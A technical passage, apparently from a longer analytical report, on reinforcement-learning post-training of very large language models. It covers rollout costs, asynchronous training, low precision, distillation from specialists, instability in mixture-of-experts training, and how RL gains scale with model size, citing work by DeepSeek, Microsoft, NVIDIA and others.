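A rough calculation shows the effect on waiting time. When the model writes many answers at once, they use nearly all the experts, so the chips must read all 7 terabytes for each new token. A rack can do that in 12 milliseconds, so a 16,000-token answer takes at least three minutes. On several servers working one after the other, each reading 64 terabytes a second, the same answer takes at least 29 minutes. Over 1,000 steps, that adds up to about 2 days on the rack and 20 days on the servers. The servers could instead work on each token at the same time, but the slower connections between them would then cause delays.

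The hardware argument is therefore reasonable for GPT-4.5, if the model was as large as Nesov thought. Reasoning training was possible but slow on the older servers. The argument is weaker for Behemoth. Its two trillion parameters would fit on two B200 servers, with 0.9 terabytes left over, and Meta did train it with large-scale reinforcement learning.

### Generating and updating at the same time

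Developers can save time with an asynchronous system like the one Meta built for Behemoth, in which some chips generate rollouts while others update the model. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used 44 servers to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model. That puts 73% of the chips on generation, close to the 70% in the worked example.

Whenever an answer finished, the software started another, so the chips did not have to wait for the slowest answer. When new weights were ready, the software paused all the unfinished answers, loaded the weights and resumed the answers where they had stopped. Without these mid-answer updates, each step took more than twice as long, so the 600 steps would have taken over 20 days instead of 10.

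One drawback is that the model learns from answers its older versions wrote, which can make training unstable. Prime Intellect limited the problem by discarding any answer that more than eight versions had worked on. Another drawback, Qin and colleagues point out, is that short answers finish first and so make up too much of the early training data.

Interruptions can also favour short answers. DeepSeek's computing cluster sometimes stops a job to make room for a more urgent one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) warns against restarting the interrupted answers from scratch, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. If interruptions come at random, once every 32,000 tokens on average, an 8,000-token answer has a 78% chance of finishing uninterrupted and a 64,000-token answer has a 14% chance. The model would gradually learn to write shorter answers. DeepSeek's software avoids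 this by saving every token as the model writes it, so an answer can continue where it stopped.

A system can get some of the time saving without using old versions of the model. Qin and colleagues kept generation and updating separate, but split long answers into pieces that could move to less busy machines. They also used one early answer to each prompt to predict how long the others would be, and started the longest first. Together with a method for guessing several tokens ahead, these changes let the system generate 44% to 104% more in the same time.

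### Using lower precision

A developer can also store each parameter in fewer bits. DeepSeek used 4-bit weights for the experts in DeepSeek-V4 when it generated rollouts. Going from 8 bits to 4 would shrink a 7-trillion-parameter model to about 3.5 terabytes, so it would fit on three B200 servers instead of six. The chips would also read half as much data for each token. DeepSeek's mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers doesn't speed up the arithmetic on current chips.

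Rounding the weights changes the probabilities the model gives to tokens. The training software uses those probabilities to decide how to change the model, so training can go wrong if the software uses more precise weights than the machines that generated the answers. DeepSeek dealt with this by also rounding the weights to 4 bits during the updates. But the probabilities can differ even without rounding. Senghaas and colleagues found that their generating and training software gave different probabilities for the same weights, and that runs could crash after several days if they did nothing about it.

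### Distilling from specialists

DeepSeek made a larger change for DeepSeek-V4. It first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, using SFT and then reinforcement learning. In earlier models, it had followed this with a final stage of reinforcement learning on all the fields together. For DeepSeek-V4, it replaced that stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists.

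The final model, or student, writes an answer, and the specialist for that field scores every token. Training reduces the difference between the two models' probabilities:

loss = sum over specialists of weight × KL(student ‖ specialist)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(student's probability ÷ specialist's probability) over the tokens that the student would write. If the student gives a token a 50% chance and the specialist gives it 10%, training pushes the student to write that token less often. Distillation gives the student feedback on every token of a wrong 16,000-token solution, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole solution a single low reward, which doesn't show which step was wrong.

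One version takes less computation because it compares the two models only on the token that the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this gave noisy feedback and often made training unstable, so it compared the two models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens. Storing those probabilities as two-byte numbers for each of the 131 million tokens in the worked example would take about 26 terabytes per specialist. DeepSeek instead saved the much smaller output of each specialist's last layer and recalculated the probabilities when it needed them. It also kept the specialists' weights in shared storage and loaded each set only when needed.

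Distillation doesn't remove the cost of reinforcement learning, because the specialists are still trained with it and the student still has to generate text. The saving depends on the size of the specialists, which DeepSeek does not state. Under the worked example's assumptions, ten specialists with 30 billion active parameters each would cost $1.25 million, the same as one run on the model with 300 billion. The greater saving would be in time, since separate teams can train the specialists in parallel and repeat a failed run without affecting the others.

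If the specialists are smaller than the student, the student may also learn their limitations, copying a weaker model's way of solving problems even where its own knowledge would have allowed a better solution. Specialists as large as the student avoid this, but each then needs a full-size reinforcement learning run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of the two DeepSeek-V4 models, has 1.6 trillion total parameters but only 49 billion active ones, so its rollouts need far less arithmetic than those of a model with 288 billion active parameters, like Behemoth. DeepSeek's success with the method is therefore limited evidence that it would have been practical for the largest models of 2025.

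## Do post-training recipes tuned on small models fail on large ones?

Full-size trials of a post-training recipe take weeks, so developers settle most of the recipe on smaller models. Meta found that its recipe for smaller models did not suit Behemoth. This can happen for several reasons, including changes in the best learning rate or length of training as models grow. The training examples and reward models may also be too weak for a stronger model. Mixture-of-experts models can become unstable during reinforcement learning. A very long pretraining run may also make the base model easier to damage in later training.

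Researchers have produced each of these problems in experiments, but mostly on models far smaller than GPT-4.5 or Behemoth.

### Learning rate, batch size and training length

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the model's parameters. A rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high can make the model lose abilities or collapse. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, explains that in pretraining, searching for the best rate at full size takes too much compute, so developers search on small proxy models. The best-known method, maximal update parametrisation, adjusts the starting weights and learning rates to the network's width so that updates have a similar effect at every width and the best learning rate setting stays about the same.

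Even in pretraining, some settings transfer from small models to large ones better than others. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) confirms that the best learning rate carries over when a mixture-of-experts model gets wider. But its method leaves out batch size, partly because earlier studies disagree about what determines the best batch size. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that the best settings also change when a training run gets longer, so developers have to correct for length as well as size.

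Reinforcement learning is harder to predict because the model generates its own training data, so a setting that changes the model also changes the data it trains on next. No method for transferring reinforcement learning settings from small models to large ones seems to be as well tested as the methods for pretraining.

Published settings suggest that the learning rate may not be the main difficulty. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a reasoning model with 35 billion active and 1 trillion total parameters, trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used the same rate with a different algorithm on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. This rate may not be the best for each size, but it worked in both cases. Other settings vary much more. Microsoft generated 128 rollouts for each problem, while the developers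 of Ring-1T, which also has a trillion total parameters, generated 8.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the best recipe depends on model size. They trained three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model to plan trips using tools such as a flight search. A plan succeeded only if it met every requirement, including the traveller's budget. Some models got partial credit for each requirement they met, some got credit only for complete success, and some started with partial credit and later switched to credit only for complete success. The data and other settings stayed the same. The table gives the percentage of successful plans on 1,000 test tasks.

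| Parameters | After SFT only | Partial credit | Success only | Partial credit, then success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 6.9 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| 3 billion | 12.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 49.9 |
| 7 billion | 19.7 | 62.8 | 60.9 | 57.0 |

The staged reward was the best for the two smaller models and the worst for the largest. With 1,000 tasks, a two-point difference could easily be chance, so the result for the smallest model is weak evidence. The six-point difference for the largest is more convincing. A developer who had chosen the staged reward on a small model and used it for the largest would still have gained 37 points over SFT, instead of 43.

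The larger model also had more ability to lose outside the training task. Partial credit gave the 7-billion-parameter model its best score on trips but lowered its average on seven sets of factual questions from 41.9% to 36.7%. The same reward raised the smallest model's average from 11.5% to 24.3%, so a developer who checked for side effects only on that model would have missed the larger model's decline.

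### Examples and rewards from weaker models

SFT on a weaker model's answers can pass on that model's limitations, as can distillation from small specialists. Too much SFT can also limit exploration during reinforcement learning, as Meta warned when it cut the SFT data for its Llama 4 models.

Microsoft AI reports a similar effect. When it trained a fresh copy of its model on reasoning generated during an earlier run, about a million examples were enough to match the earlier model. Much larger sets added little and risked leaving the copy too little room to explore. But these examples came from a model of the same size, so they don't show that examples from a weaker model make the problem worse.

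Some data choices carry over from small models to large ones. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), prompts that researchers selected with a small model also improved the training of a large one. Adding more new prompts made the results worse, so the quality of the prompts seems to have mattered more than their number.

Reward models may be less effective at training larger language models. As a language model improves, the differences between its answers become harder to judge, and a reward model that could tell a bad answer from a decent one may not be able to distinguish a decent answer from an excellent one. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) trained language models with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against the same reward models. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on mathematics,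 coding and science tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest language model to 1.9% for the largest.

The comparison by Hou and colleagues is one of the few published that go up to 200 billion parameters, and it seems to support the post-training explanation. But the larger models may have gained less because they started with higher scores. Hou and colleagues also used the same training strategy for all model sizes, so settings that suited the smallest model may have been wrong for the largest.

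In one set of runs, replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with the 32-billion-parameter one raised the 9-billion-parameter language model's average gain from 1.6 to 2.8 points. But larger language models still gained less than smaller ones even when Hou and colleagues used a 200-billion-parameter reward model, so either that reward model was also too inaccurate or something else limited the gains.

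An earlier experiment examined what happens when training exploits a reward model's mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then trained language models against the imitations. The gold score first rose and then fell, roughly according to this formula:

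gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and its starting point, measures how far training has moved the model. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 1.8, at d = 4.5. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.3, the peak rises to 3.1, at d = 10.3. A more accurate reward gives a higher peak score and allows much longer training before the score falls.

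Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, and Hou and colleagues later found the same pattern at larger sizes. But the larger model in Gao's study did not exploit the reward model more, and both models peaked at about the same distance from their starting points. This suggests that a developer could stop training a larger model at the same distance, but the study tested only two sizes, both small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits DPO and similar methods.

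The 2026 experiments by Raychev and colleagues are less reassuring. They trained models to write stories, with another language model as the judge. A larger judge usually led to better stories, even when it was already bigger than the writer. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the writers with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their best when training ended, after about 460 steps. The 4-billion-parameter writer peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter writer at about step 130. The largest writer reached the highest peak, but a developer who had chosen the training length on the smallest would have trained the largest for more than three times as many steps as it took to peak.

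When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, larger writers did better. The early decline therefore depends on the judge as well as the writer's size. The measure of quality was also a trained model, and a check with a different judge was inconclusive. In one run that scored highly on this measure, 94% of the stories had the same opening line.

These results matter most for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with RLHF and with data derived from smaller models. A weak reward could have limited its gains, but OpenAI has published no evidence of this. The problem is much smaller in reasoning training with verifiable rewards, because a software test doesn't become less accurate when a better model writes the code.

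### Unstable training in mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router chooses which experts process each token. A tiny change in the router's scores can send a token to a different expert, and the probability the model gives that token may then jump. Reinforcement learning is sensitive to such jumps.

Developers usually generate a large batch of rollouts, divide it into parts and update the model after each part. By the second update, the model differs from the one that wrote the rollouts. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

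r = probability of the token under the current model ÷ probability under the model that wrote it

The ratio determines how much each token counts in the update. GRPO sets limits on the ratio, such as 0.8 and 1.27, beyond which it stops pushing a token's probability further in the same direction. But no upper limit applies when an answer is wrong and one of its tokens has become more likely. Suppose a change of experts raises a token's probability from 5% to 50%. The ratio is then 10, so in a wrong answer this token counts ten times as much as one whose probability has not changed.

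Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, found that after each update to a Qwen model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same rollout were different. GRPO needed an extra fix to train the model properly. They also report that the problem is more pronounced in deeper models. After training collapsed, they often could not rescue it by returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings.

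A separate problem is that the software that generates outputs and the software that trains the model can disagree, and this mismatch could crash Prime Intellect's runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, small rounding differences can lead the two programs to choose different experts for the same token, even if the weights are identical. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), Inclusion AI's report on its Ring-1T model, proves that under certain conditions the mismatch grows by at least a fixed factor at every step. At 1% a step, it would double in about 70 steps, so a short trial could miss a problem that would appear in a long run.

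Results can also vary between runs on the same model. *What Broke & Why* reports that a run with ordinary GRPO on a mixture-of-experts model collapsed at step 10, but a later run on that model stayed healthy for all 50 steps.

Developers have found several ways to deal with the instability. Zheng and colleagues first used routing replay, which records the experts that the old model chose and makes the current model reuse them when calculating the ratio. This made GRPO work, but it took extra memory and communication and may have limited what the model could learn. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a later version that records the experts chosen while the model generates its answers. The training software then uses the same experts, which also reduces the mismatch between the generation and training software.

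Zheng and colleagues then replaced the ratio itself. Their algorithm, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), uses one ratio for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the ratios of its n tokens:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

If one token in a 16,000-token answer has a ratio of 10 and the others are unchanged, s is about 1.00014. That is within the range of 0.9997 to 1.0004 that Zheng and colleagues allowed, so routing one token to a different expert barely affects the update.

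*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that the average stays stable even if 10% of the tokens change experts. This depends on increases and decreases in token probabilities largely cancelling out. If a tenth of the tokens all became 1% more likely, s would be about 1.001, already outside the range. GSPO would then often leave out the whole answer, which is safe but wasteful. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, GSPO discarded about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet the model still learned faster.

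Inclusion AI used a different correction, IcePop, for Ring-1T, which has about 50 billion active parameters. IcePop computes the ratio of a token's probability in the training software to its probability in the generating software, using the same weights in both. If the ratio is between 0.5 and 5, IcePop multiplies the token's contribution to the update by that ratio. Otherwise, it ignores the token. For example, a token with a probability of 20% in training and 50% in generation has a ratio of 0.4, so IcePop ignores it.

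With IcePop, Ring-1T completed its reasoning training on answers of up to 65,536 tokens and scored 93.4% on AIME 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning can therefore work on a trillion-parameter model, but it's unclear whether IcePop was essential, because Inclusion AI compared it with other methods on a model with only 16.8 billion total parameters. In a later RLHF stage with shorter answers, the company used ordinary GRPO on the full model.

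This instability could have harmed Behemoth, though Meta has not reported any such collapse. Qwen and Inclusion AI published their fixes in July and October 2025, after Meta had already run into difficulty. But DeepSeek had trained R1, also a large mixture of experts, with GRPO by January. The problem also appears in a 30-billion-parameter model, so Meta could have noticed it in its smaller Llama 4 models, which were mixtures of experts too. A team that had tuned its recipe only on models without experts would have been more likely to miss it.

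### Does long pretraining make a model fragile?

A base model may keep improving during pretraining but become harder to train afterwards. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) applied SFT to versions of the open model OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining. They tuned the learning rate separately for each version, so one badly chosen rate can't explain the results. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after SFT, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on other tests. It did about as well as a version pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

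To find out why, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than its sensitivity to parameter changes grows. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement, so further pretraining leaves the model worse after any sizeable change to its parameters.

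Later work suggests the pretraining schedule is partly responsible. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links this to greater sensitivity to noise, based on measurements of five language models. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a higher peak learning rate reduced a related sensitivity in models with 60 million parameters, as did a training method designed to do so. Developers might therefore be able to avoid the problem without shortening pretraining, though nobody has shown this on a very large model.

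Overtraining is unlikely to explain the disappointing performance of GPT-4.5 or Behemoth, because very large models are usually trained on fewer tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues found harm in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model after about 2.5 trillion tokens, but none in the 7-billion-parameter model after up to 3 trillion. The table compares these models with larger ones.

| Model | Pretraining tokens per active parameter | Harm from long pretraining |
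|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | about 2,500 | Appeared after SFT |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | about 860 | None reported |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | about 430 | None found |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 400 | None reported |
| GPT-4.5, using Nesov's guess | 120 | Unknown |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | at least 104 | Unknown |

Tokens per active parameter may not be the right measure for mixture-of-experts models. Using total parameters would make Behemoth look even less overtrained, at about 15 tokens per parameter. If Meta used 60 trillion tokens, the top of the range implied by an outside estimate, the figure per active parameter would still be only about 208. Springer and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which could have a different threshold. But Microsoft and DeepSeek trained successful reasoning models from bases with many more tokens per active parameter than Behemoth.

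### Recipes designed to scale

To test pretraining changes for MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft built a series of eight model sizes, from 365 million active and 3.9 billion total parameters to 35.6 billion active and just over 1 trillion total. It tested proposed changes at several sizes, fitted a curve relating prediction error to compute, and calculated how much compute the existing design would need to match the new one. This helped it avoid changes that looked good on small models but lost their advantage on larger ones, which Microsoft says often happens.

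The reinforcement learning recipe relies more on settings that adjust as the model changes. Microsoft first has the model attempt each problem 16 times. If the model succeeds in fewer than 5% or more than 80% of the attempts, the software drops the problem. Otherwise, the software generates the full set of rollouts and checks the success rate again. A stronger model therefore gets harder problems without anyone choosing a new set. The penalty for long answers is also smaller on problems that the model often fails, so it can use longer answers on difficult problems.

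Microsoft also controls how varied the model's choices remain. It measures this as entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token. The target is 0.3. After each step, the software changes a number k:

- if entropy is below the target, k rises by 0.25, up to 2.5
- if entropy is above the target, k falls by 0.25, down to 0

The upper limit on the token ratio is 2.5 + k. Raising it lets training increase the probability of unlikely tokens faster, which restores variety. Microsoft found that a fixed limit needed careful tuning, because entropy could collapse or grow out of control. With the adjustable limit, a developer only has to choose the target entropy, which may carry over between model sizes better than a fixed limit.

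Some runs still collapsed after small differences between the generating and training software built up. Microsoft often could not restart from an earlier checkpoint because the damage had begun long before the collapse. Instead, it used successful answers from the failed run for SFT on the original checkpoint, then resumed reinforcement learning from there. Collapses became less frequent after it moved both programs to the same 16-bit number format and made them use the same experts. It also capped the token ratio at 50 where GRPO sets no limit.

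Microsoft also raised the maximum answer length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Longer answers are more out of date by the time the model learns from them, so Microsoft lowered the learning rate by 10%. This correction was small compared with the changes Meta had to make for Behemoth.

The finished model scored 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 73.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Microsoft lists higher coding scores for some other developers' models, including 80.6% for DeepSeek-V4. Still, Microsoft showed that a recipe can keep improving a trillion-parameter model for thousands of steps. It did not publish a comparison of the same reinforcement learning recipe at several model sizes, so it is uncertain how much the planning helped.

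MAI-Thinking-1 and Ring-1T have about half as many total parameters as Behemoth, but only 12% and 17% as many active parameters, respectively. They are good evidence that developers can manage the memory and routing problems of very large mixtures of experts, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on a model that does as much computation per token as Behemoth. The 200-billion-parameter model that Hou and colleagues trained is a closer comparison if it uses all its parameters for every token. Its gains were small, but they trained it with a reward model under a 2024 recipe, without the long reasoning training that later produced much larger improvements.

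## How much do large base models gain from more reinforcement learning?

If a developer retrains a large model and its scores jump, the base model evidently had capability that the first product didn't use. But a small model might have gained as much, and only experiments that give the same training to models of different sizes can show whether it would have.

Hou and colleagues found that larger models gained less from RLHF, perhaps because the reward models were too inaccurate to judge the strongest models' answers. In later experiments on problems whose answers a program can check, larger models mostly gained more.

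### One recipe, seven sizes

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They used GRPO on both the base models and the versions that already had ordinary post-training, and repeated each setup three times. Models of every size trained on the same problems in the same order, from easy to hard, with the same learning rate and batch size. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

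They measured the error rate L, the share of 500 new problems that a model got wrong. As training compute C grew, the error rate fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

Here N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the height of the line, and k(N) is the learning efficiency, which determines how steeply the error rate falls. The efficiency rose with size but levelled off:

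k(N) = K_max ÷ (1 + N₀ ÷ N)

For the base models, K_max was 0.135 and N₀ was 13.1 billion, so a model with 13.1 billion parameters would have half the maximum efficiency. Ten times the compute multiplies the error rate by 10^−k, so a model with k = 0.047 makes about 10% fewer errors.

The table applies the formula to several model sizes, and the last two rows extend it to models far larger than any in the experiment. The estimated maximum gain comes from a different, S-shaped curve that Tan and colleagues fitted to the first 30% of each run.

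| Parameters | k(N) | Fewer errors after 10 times the compute | Estimated maximum gain (points) | Final score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% | – | 7.0 |
| 3 billion | 0.025 | 6% | 7 | 18.2 |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 19 | 33.8 |
| 14 billion | 0.070 | 15% | 25 | 45.0 |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 33 | 54.0 |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 31 | 60.7 |
| 300 billion | 0.129 | 26% | – | – |
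| 600 billion | 0.132 | 26% | – | – |

Larger models learned more from the same number of problems at every size. They also did better at equal compute, even though a larger model then gets fewer training steps. The exception was the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, which was behind the 32-billion-parameter model early in training.

The advantage of size shrinks quickly above 32 billion parameters. Going from 7 to 32 billion doubles efficiency, while going from 72 to 600 billion raises it by only about a sixth. The estimated maximum gain falls slightly between 32 and 72 billion, although that estimate is less certain.

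The formula predicts a modest benefit from GPT-4.5's size if the model has 600 billion active parameters, as Lambert guesses. If a 72-billion-parameter model got 40% of some problems wrong and a 600-billion-parameter model got 35% wrong, ten times as much reinforcement learning would lower their error rates to about 31% and 26%. The larger model would still lead by five points, because pretraining gave it a better starting point.

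This extrapolation is risky. The experiment tested only dense models, which use every parameter for every token, while the largest recent models are often mixtures of experts. It also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, compared with 32,768 for most of R1-Zero's training. Very large models might gain more if they had room for long reasoning.

The choice of problems probably exaggerated the differences among the smallest models, because a model that solves few of the problems has little to learn from. Easier problems would have helped the smallest models and left the largest ones with little room to improve. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their coefficients depend on the test and its difficulty.

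The results also depended on the model family. When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3 models, the same formula fitted well, but the maximum efficiency was about 30% lower. The fitted values implied that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters learned slightly more slowly than a Qwen model with 32 billion. The Llama model peaked at about 50% on the test, compared with 59% for the largest Qwen model. So differences between base models other than size, most likely in their training data, can cancel out a doubling of parameters. This matters for Behemoth because critics blamed Meta's data as well as its post-training.

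Models trained on these problems also got better at other mathematics tests, but barely improved at code and science. Some of the larger models, especially those with 14 billion parameters, got worse at logic puzzles. A developer who wants a generally better large model therefore needs training tasks from many fields.

Tan and colleagues' results weaken Epoch AI's suggestion that a shortage of good tasks held back post-training, at least for mathematics. With the total amount of training held fixed, they could repeat each problem up to 25 times without noticeably hurting performance. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit, doing well on the training problems but worse on new ones.

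### Size and the choice of reward

Larger models also gained more in the travel-planning experiment by Wu and colleagues. With partial credit, reinforcement learning raised the success rate by 26 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 35 for the 3-billion model and 43 for the 7-billion model. It eliminated 28%, 40% and 54%, respectively, of the failures that remained after SFT.

But with the staged reward, which dropped partial credit later in training, the 3-billion-parameter model gained 38 points and the 7-billion one gained 37. Someone who had tried only that reward would have concluded that a larger base has no more unused capability than a smaller one. The better results with partial credit show that the recipe was at fault.

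Wu and colleagues also tried two algorithms that encourage a model to make more varied attempts. These raised the smallest model's success rate from 30% to about 37%, but lowered the largest model's from 63% to about 58%. The largest model apparently found enough good attempts without them. If this pattern holds at larger sizes, reinforcement learning on a very large model might need fewer special techniques. But the experiment stopped at 7 billion parameters, and Wu and colleagues say that the behaviour of much larger models is unknown.

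### How high can a model go?

A power law like Tan's has no ceiling above zero errors. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a curve with a ceiling described long runs more reliably:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises.

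In one comparison, B was about 2 for the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend. With that value, a developer who stops at half of C_mid gets 20% of the possible gain, and one who continues to three times C_mid gets 90%. A model that had received too little reinforcement learning would be on the early part of this curve, so its released scores would be weak evidence of its ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 processor-hours and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 17 billion active parameters, for 50,000. Scout had a much higher ceiling and beat the smaller model's result with about a sixth of the compute. For both models, the researchers fitted a curve to the early part of the run and correctly predicted the rest.

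*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes model size as the most effective of the four ways to scale up training in this work. That is a strong conclusion to draw from two models, because besides being larger, Scout has a different architecture and probably newer training data, either of which could have raised its ceiling.

Scout was one of the two Llama 4 models that critics panned, but it improved with a carefully tested training recipe. This makes weak post-training a more plausible cause of Llama 4's poor reception, although we can't infer from it how Scout would have compared with rival models of its own size.

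The training recipe could matter as much as model size. With a basic recipe, Khatri and colleagues raised the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the last layer. In Tan's experiment, increasing the parameters from 32 to 72 billion added seven points. The tests were different, so the comparison is rough. With the recommended recipe, the extra precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped Scout.

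Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. A developer who could run only short trials on a large model might therefore have rejected settings that would have worked best in a full run.

### Retraining Llama 3.1 405B

*Llama-Nemotron* (Bercovich, Levy, Golan et al., 2025) describes how NVIDIA improved Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest dense model, by turning it into a reasoning model called Llama-Nemotron Ultra. NVIDIA did more than redo the post-training, so not all of the improvement came from capability the original model already had.

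NVIDIA started with Meta's post-trained version of the model. It first made the model smaller and faster by trying less compute-intensive replacements for each layer, such as layers without attention, and choosing the best combination that fitted on eight H100 chips. The resulting model had 253 billion parameters. To recover lost performance, NVIDIA trained it on 65 billion tokens with distillation and on another 88 billion with ordinary pretraining.

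NVIDIA next ran SFT on 33 million examples, about 4 million of which contained long reasoning, most of it from DeepSeek-R1. It then used reinforcement learning to improve scientific reasoning, with 16 rollouts for each of 72 questions per step. It left out questions that a smaller model solved at least 75% of the time, and moved gradually from easier questions to harder ones. Short final stages improved instruction following and general helpfulness.

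The reasoning stage took about 140,000 chip-hours, or about ten days on the 576 chips NVIDIA used. At $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost $280,000. That is less than a quarter of the cost in the earlier worked example for a model of similar size, partly because NVIDIA generated a seventh as many rollouts in each step. Under that example's assumptions, pretraining Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 29 million chip-hours, so the reinforcement learning added about 0.5% to the pretraining compute.

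On AIME 2024, the score rose from 20.0% for the original model to 80.8% for Ultra. On AIME 2025, which was less likely to be in the training data, it rose from zero to 72.5%, and on the science questions in GPQA, from 43.4% to 76.0%.

Part of this improvement came before the new post-training, including about 40% of the total gain on MATH-500, a set of school competition problems. The original model scored 69.6% on this test. The smaller model scored 80.4% after its additional pretraining, 96.6% after SFT and 97.0% at the end.

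SFT produced most of the remaining gains, which are harder to interpret because the model learned from millions of solutions from another model and may have acquired new skills rather than revealed old ones. Gains from reinforcement learning are better evidence of unused capability because the model learns from its own attempts. Between the SFT checkpoint and the final model, the GPQA score rose from 66.4% to 76.0%. The final score was higher than the 71.5% scored by DeepSeek-R1, which had supplied the reasoning examples.

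NVIDIA had SFT checkpoints with higher scores, but started reinforcement learning from an earlier one because it led to better final results. Meta had given a similar reason for limiting SFT on Llama 4.

When users switch off Ultra's reasoning, it scores 20.0% on AIME 2024, the same as the original Llama model. The exact match is probably a coincidence, since the test has only 30 questions, but nearly all of the improvement disappears when the model can't reason at length. GPT-4.5 also answered without a chain of thought.

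Ultra also beat the scores Meta had claimed for Behemoth. On a set of recent programming problems, Ultra scored 68.1% and Behemoth 49.4%. The difference was much smaller on GPQA, where Behemoth scored 73.7%, and on MATH-500, where it scored 95.0%. Meta had used somewhat less compute to pretrain Ultra's base model than it used for Behemoth. Behemoth might therefore have improved a lot at programming with long reasoning, unless flaws in its base model would have prevented it.

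### The cleaner case of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a better test of unused capability because it had no supervised fine-tuning. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Khatri and colleagues put the compute for this training at 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining.

DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 training steps, and the model's score jumped. The shorter limit had been holding the score down, so anyone who stopped the run at 8,000 steps would have underestimated the base model, even though training had already included four million attempts.

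Some of the base model's ability may have remained unused even in R1. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and it reports that R1 was not much better than V3 at this work. R1-Zero solved 12.2% of the problems on Aider's code-editing test. The final R1 solved 53.3%, and most of the improvement came after DeepSeek added a large SFT stage with code-engineering examples.

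But DeepSeek-V3-Base may have been unusually well prepared for reasoning training. Its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. A large model pretrained on older or less suitable data might gain less from the same training.

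The table compares DeepSeek's models with NVIDIA's three Llama-Nemotron models. Scores are percentages before and after retraining, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Change | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Disclosed cost of reinforcement learning | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
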